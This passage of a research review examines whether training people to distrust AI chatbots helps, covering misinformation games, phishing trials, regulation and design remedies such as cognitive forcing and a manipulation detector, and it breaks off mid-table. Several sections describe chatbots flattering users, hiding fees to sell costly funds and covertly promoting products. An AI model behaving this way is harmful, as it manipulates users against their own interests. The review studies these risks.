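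### Did the games teach judgment or distrust?

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. The original researchers had concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation, mainly because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing.

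Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection to separate judgment from distrust. People who played the games became slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones (*d* = 0.17), but they did not improve significantly more than the control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing (*d* = 0.09). Players also became more inclined to call any headline false (*d* = 0.57), and this shift was significantly larger than in the control groups (*d* = 0.16).

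The original researchers had pointed out that ratings of false headlines fell much further than ratings of true ones. Distrust alone can produce this pattern, without any improvement in judgment. Suppose a player believes 93% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling them apart, she might believe 84% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones. That is a drop of 19 points for false headlines and only 9 for true ones, because most of the true headlines had seemed so plausible that a little extra suspicion didn't change her mind.

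New experiments have mostly supported the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the original studies with 353 Canadian students and a larger number of true posts. Playing *Bad News* lowered students' belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, and did not improve their ability to tell the two apart.

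The main exception was a study of about 1,000 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone in that study saw the same set of headlines before the game and another set afterward, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indians but swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Both the improvement and the shift toward distrust disappeared. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could have missed a smaller one.

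Some of the games' developers responded by adding exercises that gave players feedback on their judgments (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). According to figures compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues, players who got the exercises in one large experiment improved their discernment by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations, while discernment fell by 0.05 among those who only played the game. The shift toward distrust was also about half as large with the exercises (0.16 instead of 0.35). Feedback had also helped Bahner's engineering students.

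The other reply is a meta-analysis of inoculation trials by Simchon and colleagues (2025), which used signal detection. Van der Linden, who worked on it, and his colleagues report that inoculation made people better at recognizing manipulation without making them unduly skeptical of credible content. That could be true of inoculation overall even if the games did little, since videos and texts may work better. For the original version of *Bad News*, there is stronger evidence that it increases distrust than that it improves judgment.

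Being able to recognize manipulation may not help people decide what is true, because a frightening headline, such as one about a hospital fire, can still be accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Pennycook and colleagues (2024), who found that inoculation helped people tell true content from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

People may also fail to use the skill when nobody prompts them. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the evidence comes from asking people directly whether a post uses a technique. When they tested inoculation in a feed, it had a limited effect. By contrast, in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) tested 2,430 people in Britain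 on a simulated platform and found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation more effectively than labeling posts as false.

### How quickly the lessons fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how fast inoculation wears off (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*). Some people received a booster, a second lesson about nine days after the first. The table gives the effect sizes, in standard deviations, for a text, a game and a video.

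| Lesson | Right afterward | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the scientific consensus about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Short video on emotional language | 0.30 | Tested in a separate experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each lesson had its own test. The test for the text measured whether a misleading petition lowered people's estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming. The text had prepared readers for that same argument, which may explain why the lesson lasted. Players of *Bad News* rated misleading posts they had not seen in the game. Since this result counts only misleading posts, the effect that faded may have been distrust of posts in general.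 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in an earlier experiment with the game that players' extra distrust had disappeared nine weeks later.

The video's effect was small, and the evidence on how long it lasted is mixed. A separate experiment measured the effect at several points in time, and according to the paper's discussion, the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks. But in the fifth experiment, the video still had a significant effect after 29 days without any booster, possibly because people took a test right after watching it. Maertens and colleagues think that such tests can act as boosters, and in the earlier work on *Bad News*, the effect lasted 13 weeks among players who kept taking tests.

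The content of the booster seems to matter. The most effective booster after the video explained again how to spot manipulative emotional language (0.44). A booster that only reminded people of the danger of misinformation did about as well (0.26) as no booster (0.23). Maertens and colleagues conclude that lessons last when people remember what they learned, and that motivation matters less.

Memory can't fully explain this, however. Showing people the original video again improved their memory of it slightly more than the new explanation did, yet it left them hardly better at spotting manipulation (0.25) than people who got no booster. Perhaps a new explanation helps people apply an idea in a way that a repeat doesn't. The text booster's benefit is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the difference between people with and without the booster was not significant (*p* = 0.085).

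### Phishing training at a hospital

Phishing trials can measure what people do at work, weeks after a lesson, when they aren't expecting a test. The most informative is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in which Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. About once a month, each employee received a fake phishing email, for example about a change to the vacation policy. Those who clicked on the link saw an error message if they were in the control group. The others saw one of four lessons:

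- a page of general tips
- a page pointing out the warning signs in the email they had just fallen for
- a question-and-answer exercise about phishing in general
- a question-and-answer exercise about that same email

Employees in the training groups clicked on the fake emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

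None of the four lessons clearly beat the others. Among employees who got a question-and-answer exercise, those who finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who didn't. Employees who finished a page of tips had no such advantage. Ho and colleagues think this is some evidence that the exercises taught people something, because if employees who finish lessons were just more careful, those who finished a page of tips should have clicked less too.

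This argument is weaker than it seems because finishing an exercise is a better sign of a careful person than finishing a page of tips. An employee could finish the tips by scrolling down and pressing a button, but had to answer every question to finish an exercise. The evidence favors the exercises, but the trial doesn't establish that they are more effective.

The overall effect was small partly because employees barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. The 1.7-point average also includes people who never clicked on a fake email and so never saw a lesson. The effect on employees who did see one was probably larger.

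Requiring a lesson may not solve the problem, though. The medical center also requires a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes, and employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't done so for over a year. The researchers did not assign the course dates, but these depended largely on when each employee had joined, so the comparison is reasonably good evidence that a recent course gave little protection.

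In earlier research, phishing training worked better in the laboratory than in the workplace. It usually helped volunteers in laboratory studies, who sometimes spent 15 minutes on it. In a workplace trial with 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues describe, people who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who received none. A later trial by the same researchers found that training had a small benefit, but an email warning employees about the consequences of clicking again worked just as well.

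This last result seems to conflict with the misinformation experiments, in which a reminder of the danger added almost nothing. Participants in those experiments may already have been looking for manipulation because the researchers had asked them about it. Employees reading their email are thinking about other things, so reminding them to look for phishing could help more than teaching them how to recognize it. Chatbot users, like these employees, are usually not looking for manipulation.

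### Training delivered by a chatbot

In the hospital trial, employees who opened the same exercise saw the same questions, whatever they already knew. An AI trainer could adapt the lesson to each person and have them practice in a conversation. Szabó and colleagues tested this with a chatbot named Forty, which used GPT-4o. Forty first argued for popular misconceptions, such as false ideas about binge drinking, and then helped people work out why those ideas were wrong.

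The analysis included 61 people, who each took part in four sessions on different topics. They talked with the chatbot Forty in one session, read an essay supporting the true claim in another, wrote their own replies to the misconceptions in a third, and had no lesson in the remaining one. In each session, they then read a persuasive article full of misinformation and rated their certainty in the true claim on a 15-point scale before and after reading it. On average, the article lowered their certainty by 2.2 points after no lesson, 1.8 after the essay, 1.6 after the writing task and 0.5 after the chatbot.

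The chatbot looks much better than the alternatives in these figures, but the evidence is fragile. A test of all four conditions together found no significant difference (*p* = 0.09), though a direct comparison of the chatbot with no lesson found one (*p* = 0.001). Another analysis, which accounted for differences between people and between topics, estimated the chatbot's advantage over no lesson at only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

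The ranking also depends on the starting point. Over the whole session, people lost 0.5 points of certainty with the essay and 1.4 with the chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with the other averages, because the chatbot had slightly raised people's certainty before they read the article. Szabó and colleagues removed outliers, and if they did so separately for each comparison, the averages would come from somewhat different sets of people.

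People also read the article immediately after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot's help lasts. It can't show better judgment either, because the article was always wrong. An AI trainer should therefore sometimes argue for something true and see whether the learner accepts it. Afterward, it should tell the learner which arguments were sound, since feedback helped in the misinformation games.

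### From a fixed trick to a tailored conversation

A misleading headline or phishing email stays the same while someone reads it, so a person who has learned about false dichotomies can spot one if it's there. A persuasive chatbot can drop an argument that isn't working and try another, using what the user has just told it. It also may not need any of the techniques in the videos. The bank's chatbot that recommends an expensive fund can describe the fund's past returns accurately and leave out the fees, without using any emotional language that the user could notice.

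In the hospital trial, changing the subject of an email altered the share of people who clicked by up to 29 percentage points, while training altered it by less than 2. A phisher can try several subjects and keep the one that works. A company can do the same with a chatbot's sales pitch, or let the chatbot adjust its pitch to each customer. Tests that use a fixed set of headlines or emails will therefore tend to overstate how well a lesson protects people from an opponent that adapts.

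Flattery is even further from the situations this training covers. Players of *Bad News* learn to be suspicious of posts that attack, frighten or impersonate, but a chatbot does none of these things when it tells a woman she was right about her sister.

Habits that don't depend on spotting a trick may carry over better. A customer who always compares fees on another website before she invests is protected even if the chatbot's pitch seems fair to her. The same goes for someone who always asks about a quarrel without revealing which side she was on. People still have to remember these habits, and the misinformation experiments suggest that a second, differently worded lesson after a week or two could help. Trials of such habits with chatbots have so far followed people for two days at most.

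## What skepticism costs the people who learn it

If a lesson in skepticism lasts, its side effects may last too. Someone who has learned to doubt a chatbot may reject good advice, as the Estonian students did when they rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers. They may also start to doubt sources that deserve trust, overrate their own judgment, or spend more time checking than it's worth. Researchers have measured the rejection of good advice fairly well, but they have measured the other effects much less well.

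### Turning down true corrections

The 28% reduction in persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison found was a loss because ChatGPT was giving people accurate information. They asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that when an immigrant takes a job, there is one less for a citizen. Of the people they first surveyed, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of these claims. Each participant then discussed one such claim with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

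Some participants saw no message beforehand. Others read a general caution that AI can be biased and isn't a definitive source. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. Half of this group also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a photo of him with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in ChatGPT's effect |
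|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| General caution | About the same | None detected |
| Training data favor the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Among people who saw no message, 34.4% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. The general caution seems to have done much less harm, although within the margin of error it could have reduced ChatGPT's effect by up to about a sixth.

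People who saw the strongest message wrote and argued more, but they became less likely to accept a correction. A teacher might have mistaken their extra arguing for better critical thinking. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20), so they might miss later corrections too.

Interested parties can easily use this kind of message. Altman had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden and $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, so DiGiuseppe and Robison could tell Republicans about the first donation and Democrats about the second. Everything they told people was true, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Politicians already make similar attacks. Trump has often called AI "woke," and prominent Democrats have also questioned its neutrality. A politician whose claims a chatbot keeps correcting has a reason to teach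 supporters that it is biased against them, and could present this as AI literacy.

But the experiment can't show whether the message did more harm than good. ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view, so nobody knows how much the same message would have protected people from a misleading chatbot. Economists' consensus can also be wrong, and some doubt about a chatbot with a real political slant would be reasonable.

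Conversations about conspiracy theories better indicate how much people could lose by learning skepticism. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

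The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people "very effectively." A user who had learned to ignore any chatbot with such instructions would have ignored mostly accurate evidence. But mild distrust may do less harm. People with minimal trust in AI still lowered their belief by an estimated 10 points out of 100, compared with averages of 12 and 17 points in the two main experiments. Costello and colleagues measured trust but didn't try to change it, so other differences between trusting and distrusting people could explain the gap.

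People may also mainly distrust answers they don't want to hear. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team passed up the right answer 64.5% of the time. If a lesson makes people more suspicious without changing this preference for agreement, they could reject more corrections and still accept flattery.

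People can also lose the benefits of AI by not using it at all. Futurism's *Mirror World* describes a survey of 234 undergraduates in which those with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI for writing assignments. The survey doesn't show that learning about AI makes people less willing to use it. The less willing students also may not have lost anything, since students may learn more by writing their own papers.

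### Becoming suspicious of reliable sources

Lessons about one unreliable source might make people doubt others. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested this with misinformation in 2024 research summarized by the University of Zurich. They showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips or news about misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a scale of 1 to 4. The table shows how many points the American ratings differed from those of a control group.

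| What the posts contained | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks emphasizing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks emphasizing the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
| News about the threat of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
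| The same, with a note that misinformation is uncommon | −0.27 | −0.13 |

In Poland, four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true statements, while only the fact-checks lowered belief in false ones. None of the six had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

Hoes points out that in many Western democracies, people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small drop in belief in true statements can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones. If losing a point of belief in a true claim does as much harm as losing a point in a false claim does good, the fact-checks in the first row do more good than harm only for someone when at least 23% of the claims she reads are false.

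Several points count against this worry. The tips for spotting misinformation, the closest of the six to a literacy lesson, didn't significantly lower belief in true statements in either the United States or Poland. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones. The researchers had also chosen true statements that seemed about as plausible as the invented ones, and becoming a little less sure of an unfamiliar claim is a smaller problem than losing faith in a reliable newspaper. Trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions mostly didn't change. The meta-analysis of inoculation trials by Simchon and colleagues also found no undue skepticism toward credible content.

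A single lesson therefore seems unlikely to make people cynical for long. Repeated lessons might, but a one-week follow-up after two posts is too limited to test this. The evidence on AI lessons is thinner. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message lowered it by 0.10 standard deviations. Neither result shows whether people who learn to doubt chatbots also come to doubt their doctors or newspapers.

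### Overconfidence and false security

Training could also make people too sure of themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21). A second experiment found almost the same correlation (0.20), even though the researchers had promised participants money for accurate estimates.

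In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, researcher Robin Welsch said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." But his team's experiments can't show that literacy causes overconfidence, because nobody received training. Participants also rated their own literacy, so those who think highly of their abilities in general would tend to give themselves high marks for both literacy and logic.

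The correlation is also small. Participants one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their scores by only about 0.7 problems more than average participants did. The correlation was weaker for how critically people said they judge AI, which is closer to what most lessons try to teach, and it was significant only in the second experiment (0.14).

Using AI may not be the main reason for the overconfidence, either. In the second experiment, 207 people solved the problems without AI and overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems, compared with 3.8 for those who used it. Fernandes and colleagues didn't ask the group without AI to rate their AI literacy, so they couldn't check whether people who call themselves AI-literate also overrate themselves when they work without AI.

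The randomized trial of a video on next-word prediction gives better evidence that lessons can raise confidence, because the video made people feel more capable with AI. But people can feel more capable without misjudging how well they did. Researchers could easily measure overconfidence in trials like the one with the French workshop by asking trained and untrained pupils how many problems they think they solved.

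Warning labels might create false security in another way, by leading users to assume that chatbots without one are safe. Research on web browsers makes this plausible. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, cites a study in which people took a picture of a lock on a web page as proof that the page was secure, although any website can display one. But unlike a lock, a warning is meant to worry people, and the labels on flattering chatbots lowered trust. There is no comparable evidence that AI labels create false security. Researchers could test this by labeling some chatbots and not others, then comparing users' trust in the unlabeled ones with that of people who had never seen a label.

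### When checking is worth the time

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ignoring security advice can be rational, though companies often blame it on laziness. He was mainly concerned with the time the advice takes, because everyone who follows it has to make an effort every day, while only the few who would have become victims benefit.

He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours sorting out the problem, an average of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Even if the habit prevented all phishing, it would take far more time than it saved.

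Herley wanted the people who write security advice to consider how much of users' time it takes, put the most important advice first and drop advice that no longer helps. He thought they tended to talk about the worst case, whereas users care about what usually happens. He didn't conclude that security advice is worthless or that people should ignore it.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do, exceeds the time needed to check it. The table applies this rule to two questions, using assumed figures throughout and expressing harm as lost time.

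| | Year a film came out, to settle an argument with friends | Dose of a painkiller for a toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong (assumed) | 5% | 1% |
| Harm if it is wrong (assumed) | 1 minute | 200 hours |
| Expected harm without checking | 3 seconds | 2 hours |
| Time to check (assumed) | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

Only the dose is worth checking, even though the answer about the film is five times as likely to be wrong. With these figures, checking the dose is worth a parent's time unless the chance of an error is below about 1 in 2,400. Measuring the harm of a child's illness in hours is crude, but a higher figure would strengthen the case for checking.

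The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If reading the package leaflet reveals only half of wrong doses, the check saves an average of one hour instead of two, which is still far more than the five minutes it takes. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may reveal far fewer errors.

By this rule, "always verify" is bad advice. For someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, checking each answer for a minute takes about 120 hours a year. Checking only the most important answer each day takes six. The Australian animation that taught people which health questions were risky fits the rule better. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help people choose which ones to check. Herley describes how users learned to ignore browser warnings about website certificates, nearly all of which were false alarms.

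Checking is more worthwhile with chatbots than with phishing. Banks usually refunded phishing losses, but someone who makes a bad decision on a chatbot's advice usually bears the loss herself. Chatbot errors are also much more common than successful phishing attacks. A user who considers only her own time may check too little when the error would hurt someone else, such as a nurse's patient.

The rule is harder to apply to flattery, because a user can rarely estimate the chance that a chatbot has wrongly taken her side. A habit that takes little effort can still be worthwhile. Asking about a quarrel without revealing which side she was on takes her a few extra seconds, so it is worth doing even if it seldom changes the answer.

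People seem to respond to the stakes, though not enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline. With no money at stake, those who had AI advice almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. They were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for people without AI. Paying people for accuracy only partly corrected this. Because the advice was wrong so often, even distrusting all of it would have helped.

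### Who pays most

Whether distrusting a chatbot helps or harms someone depends on what they would rely on instead. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 90% of tenants' legal questions correctly. One tenant has a lawyer friend who would be right 95% of the time, while another can only guess and would be right half the time. If both learn to distrust the chatbot, the first tenant's chance of a right answer rises by 5 percentage points whenever she asks her friend instead, and the second tenant's falls by 40 points whenever she relies on her own guess.

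Checking also takes longer for people who know less. A pharmacist can confirm a dose in a few seconds, whereas someone who doesn't know the drug's other names may need half an hour, which a person with two jobs may not have. Advice to verify everything therefore puts the largest burden on people with the least knowledge and time. Even if they tried as hard as everyone else to follow it, they would check fewer answers and miss more errors.

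Distrust can hurt experts too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was right, the tutors were more likely than the public to give a wrong answer in three of the four versions of the advice. The gap disappeared when the AI gave only written reasons for its suggestions. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI, so the tutors weren't simply worse at the task. Perhaps experts reject advice more readily because they trust their own judgment, and this does little harm when their judgment is good.

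Another possible harm is self-blame. A course that teaches people to check every important answer also teaches them that a missed error is their own fault. Someone who loses money on a chatbot's advice may then be too ashamed to complain or ask for help. This is plausible, but trials of AI training have measured trust, choices and accuracy, and haven't followed people who later came to harm.

The evidence on whether skepticism burdens some people more than others is nearly as limited. A trial could compare results for people who can easily reach a doctor and people who can't, or for people with more and less free time. It would also have to record what people did after rejecting a chatbot's advice.

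## Who carries the burden: users, designers or developers

A user who checks a chatbot's answer is often making up for someone else's decision. For example, a bank's chatbot might recommend an expensive fund. A developer trained the language model behind it, a designer at the bank wrote its instructions and laid out the chat window, and the customer decides whether to buy. Any of them could prevent a bad purchase. The developer could train the model not to leave out fees, the designer could show the fees beside every recommendation, and the customer could look them up.

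### What the law requires, and from whom

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to train their staff and do their best to ensure that they know enough about AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, softened this duty. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies must still support AI literacy among employees and others who act on their behalf, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

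A guarantee would have been hard to honor, since doctors with 20 hours of training still followed errors planted in a chatbot's output. But a company can now comply by offering a course that teaches people very little, like the yearly security course at the California hospital. Article 4 also leaves out customers, so the bank has to support the adviser who uses the chatbot at work but doesn't have to teach the customer.

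American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. California's SB 243 has applied to them since January 2026, and New York has had a similar law since November 2025. SB 243 exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, so it wouldn't normally cover the bank's chatbot.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Does it rely on users' awareness? |
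|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Companies that provide or use AI | Support AI literacy among staff | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbot providers | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who markets or uses an AI system | Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | No |
| California SB 243, disclosure | Operators of companion chatbots | Say that the chatbot isn't human if users could think it is, and remind known minors every three hours | Yes |
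| California SB 243, safety | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from known minors | No |
| New York's companion law, disclosure | Operators of AI companions | Remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human | Yes |
| New York's companion law, safety | Operators of AI companions | Keep a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts | No |

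All these rules require companies to act, but many protect people only if they notice a message and change what they do. The evidence that they will is poor. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions to persuade made it less persuasive, but labeling it as AI didn't. None of the disclosure rules in the table requires more than an AI label or reminder.

Even disclosing a commercial motive may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, fewer than one in four people noticed that the chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. It also cites an experiment in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

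Even if the reminders for companion chatbots don't reduce persuasion, they may be useful in other ways, such as breaking up a very long session. SB 243 also lets people injured by an operator's violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a reason to prevent harm even when users don't see it coming, although users still have to recognize the harm afterward to sue.

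### Changing people or changing the system

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticized their field for concentrating on individuals. They argue that policies that try to improve people's choices usually achieve little, and draw attention and support away from policies that change the rules and incentives people live under. This gives companies that oppose regulation a reason to promote policies aimed at individual choices. The oil company BP, for example, popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which directs attention to drivers and away from oil producers.

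A similar argument can be made about AI. A developer that pays for school lessons on flattery can say it is dealing with the problem while its chatbot keeps flattering people. This would be a good reason for caution even if the lessons worked.

The best evidence that individual remedies displace systemic ones comes from climate policy. In experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a milder measure, which enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. The drop disappeared when the researchers told people how little the milder measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Individual remedies may therefore weaken support for systemic ones less if their supporters are honest about how well they work. Researchers could test this for AI by telling one group of voters about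 a literacy program, a second group about the program and its results, and a third group about neither, then asking all three whether they support limits on flattering chatbots.

In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff defend one kind of individual remedy, the boost, which gives people a skill they can use elsewhere. For example, a patient who learns to restate a risk of 1% as "10 out of 1,000 people" can do so with any doctor and any disease. A nudge, by contrast, changes how a choice is presented, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and people may choose differently without learning anything. Boosts require people's cooperation and leave them free to use the skill for their own goals.

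Boosts have a clear advantage when nobody else will protect the user. A scammer who runs a freely available model on his own computer won't add a warning, and regulators may not be able to reach him. A habit such as comparing fees on another website protects the customer from the scammer's chatbot as well as the bank's. It also lets her decide whether the expensive fund suits her, whereas a developer that trains its model to avoid persuasion has to decide for everyone which arguments are acceptable.

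However, a skill carries over to other products only if people remember and use it, and after phishing training they often don't. Training also has trouble reaching enough people. Suppose a course reaches a tenth of a chatbot's users and halves the harm that flattery does to them. It prevents 5% of the total harm. The developer would prevent more by reducing that harm by just 6% for every user. These figures are invented, but they show how a small product change that reaches everyone can prevent more harm than an effective course that reaches few. The change doesn't help people who use a different chatbot, though, so the two remedies partly protect different people.

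### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also add a step to the product that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. This technique, called cognitive forcing, doesn't rely on users remembering their training. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 Americans. For each photo of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, and on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

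Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
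| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On this measure, forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with no AI. When the whole decision was counted, including the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

Forcing didn't raise accuracy across all questions, probably because it also made people reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. If the AI were right 90% of the time, forcing would make people slightly less accurate overall (about 63% instead of 66%). These estimates are rough, and the difference is too small to rely on. Still, forcing seems best suited to decisions where accepting a wrong answer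 does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the whole decision for people who enjoy hard thinking (from 2% to 11% correct), but not for people who don't (from 3% to 6%). But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively. The inequality is therefore less certain than the paper's summary suggests. If it held up, it would matter a great deal, because people who don't enjoy checking need the most help.

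Another obstacle is that people tended to handle wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to put up with forcing steps, but says consumers usually abandon products that demand effort. A company that adds such a step to a shopping chatbot may lose customers to a competitor.

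Forcing also fails in some settings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. None of three forcing steps reduced the bias's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Perhaps this is because nothing in a psychiatric case is as easy to check as a meal, where people who stop to think can see that the AI has missed the rice.

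An experiment on similar decisions suggests that changing the advice may work better than slowing people down. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, they treated different groups alike. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. But when the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This required no training or extra effort from the participants. The risk is that people would also ignore a flag when it was right.

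Designers may be able to avoid slowing everyone down by adapting the AI's behavior to each user's level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. The paper then tested an AI that gave reasons against its own advice when a user's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance combined by up to 38%. Forced pauses when trust was high reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not reduce under-reliance.

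The method relied on asking users after each problem, once they had seen the right answer, how much they trusted the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately enough from users' behavior alone. A chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel has no right answer to show users afterward, and people would soon tire of reporting their trust.

### A detector that watches the conversation

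A separate program can also look for manipulation while the user gets on with the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one called AI Watchdog, which appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A second language model reads each reply, and the dog barks when that model detects one of five tactics:

- flattering the user
- favoring a brand
- claiming human experiences or feelings
- slipping in a topic the user never raised
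- giving harmful advice

In their experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. After each of those 10 replies, people could accept or decline what the chatbot was steering them toward.

| What people received | How often they followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% |
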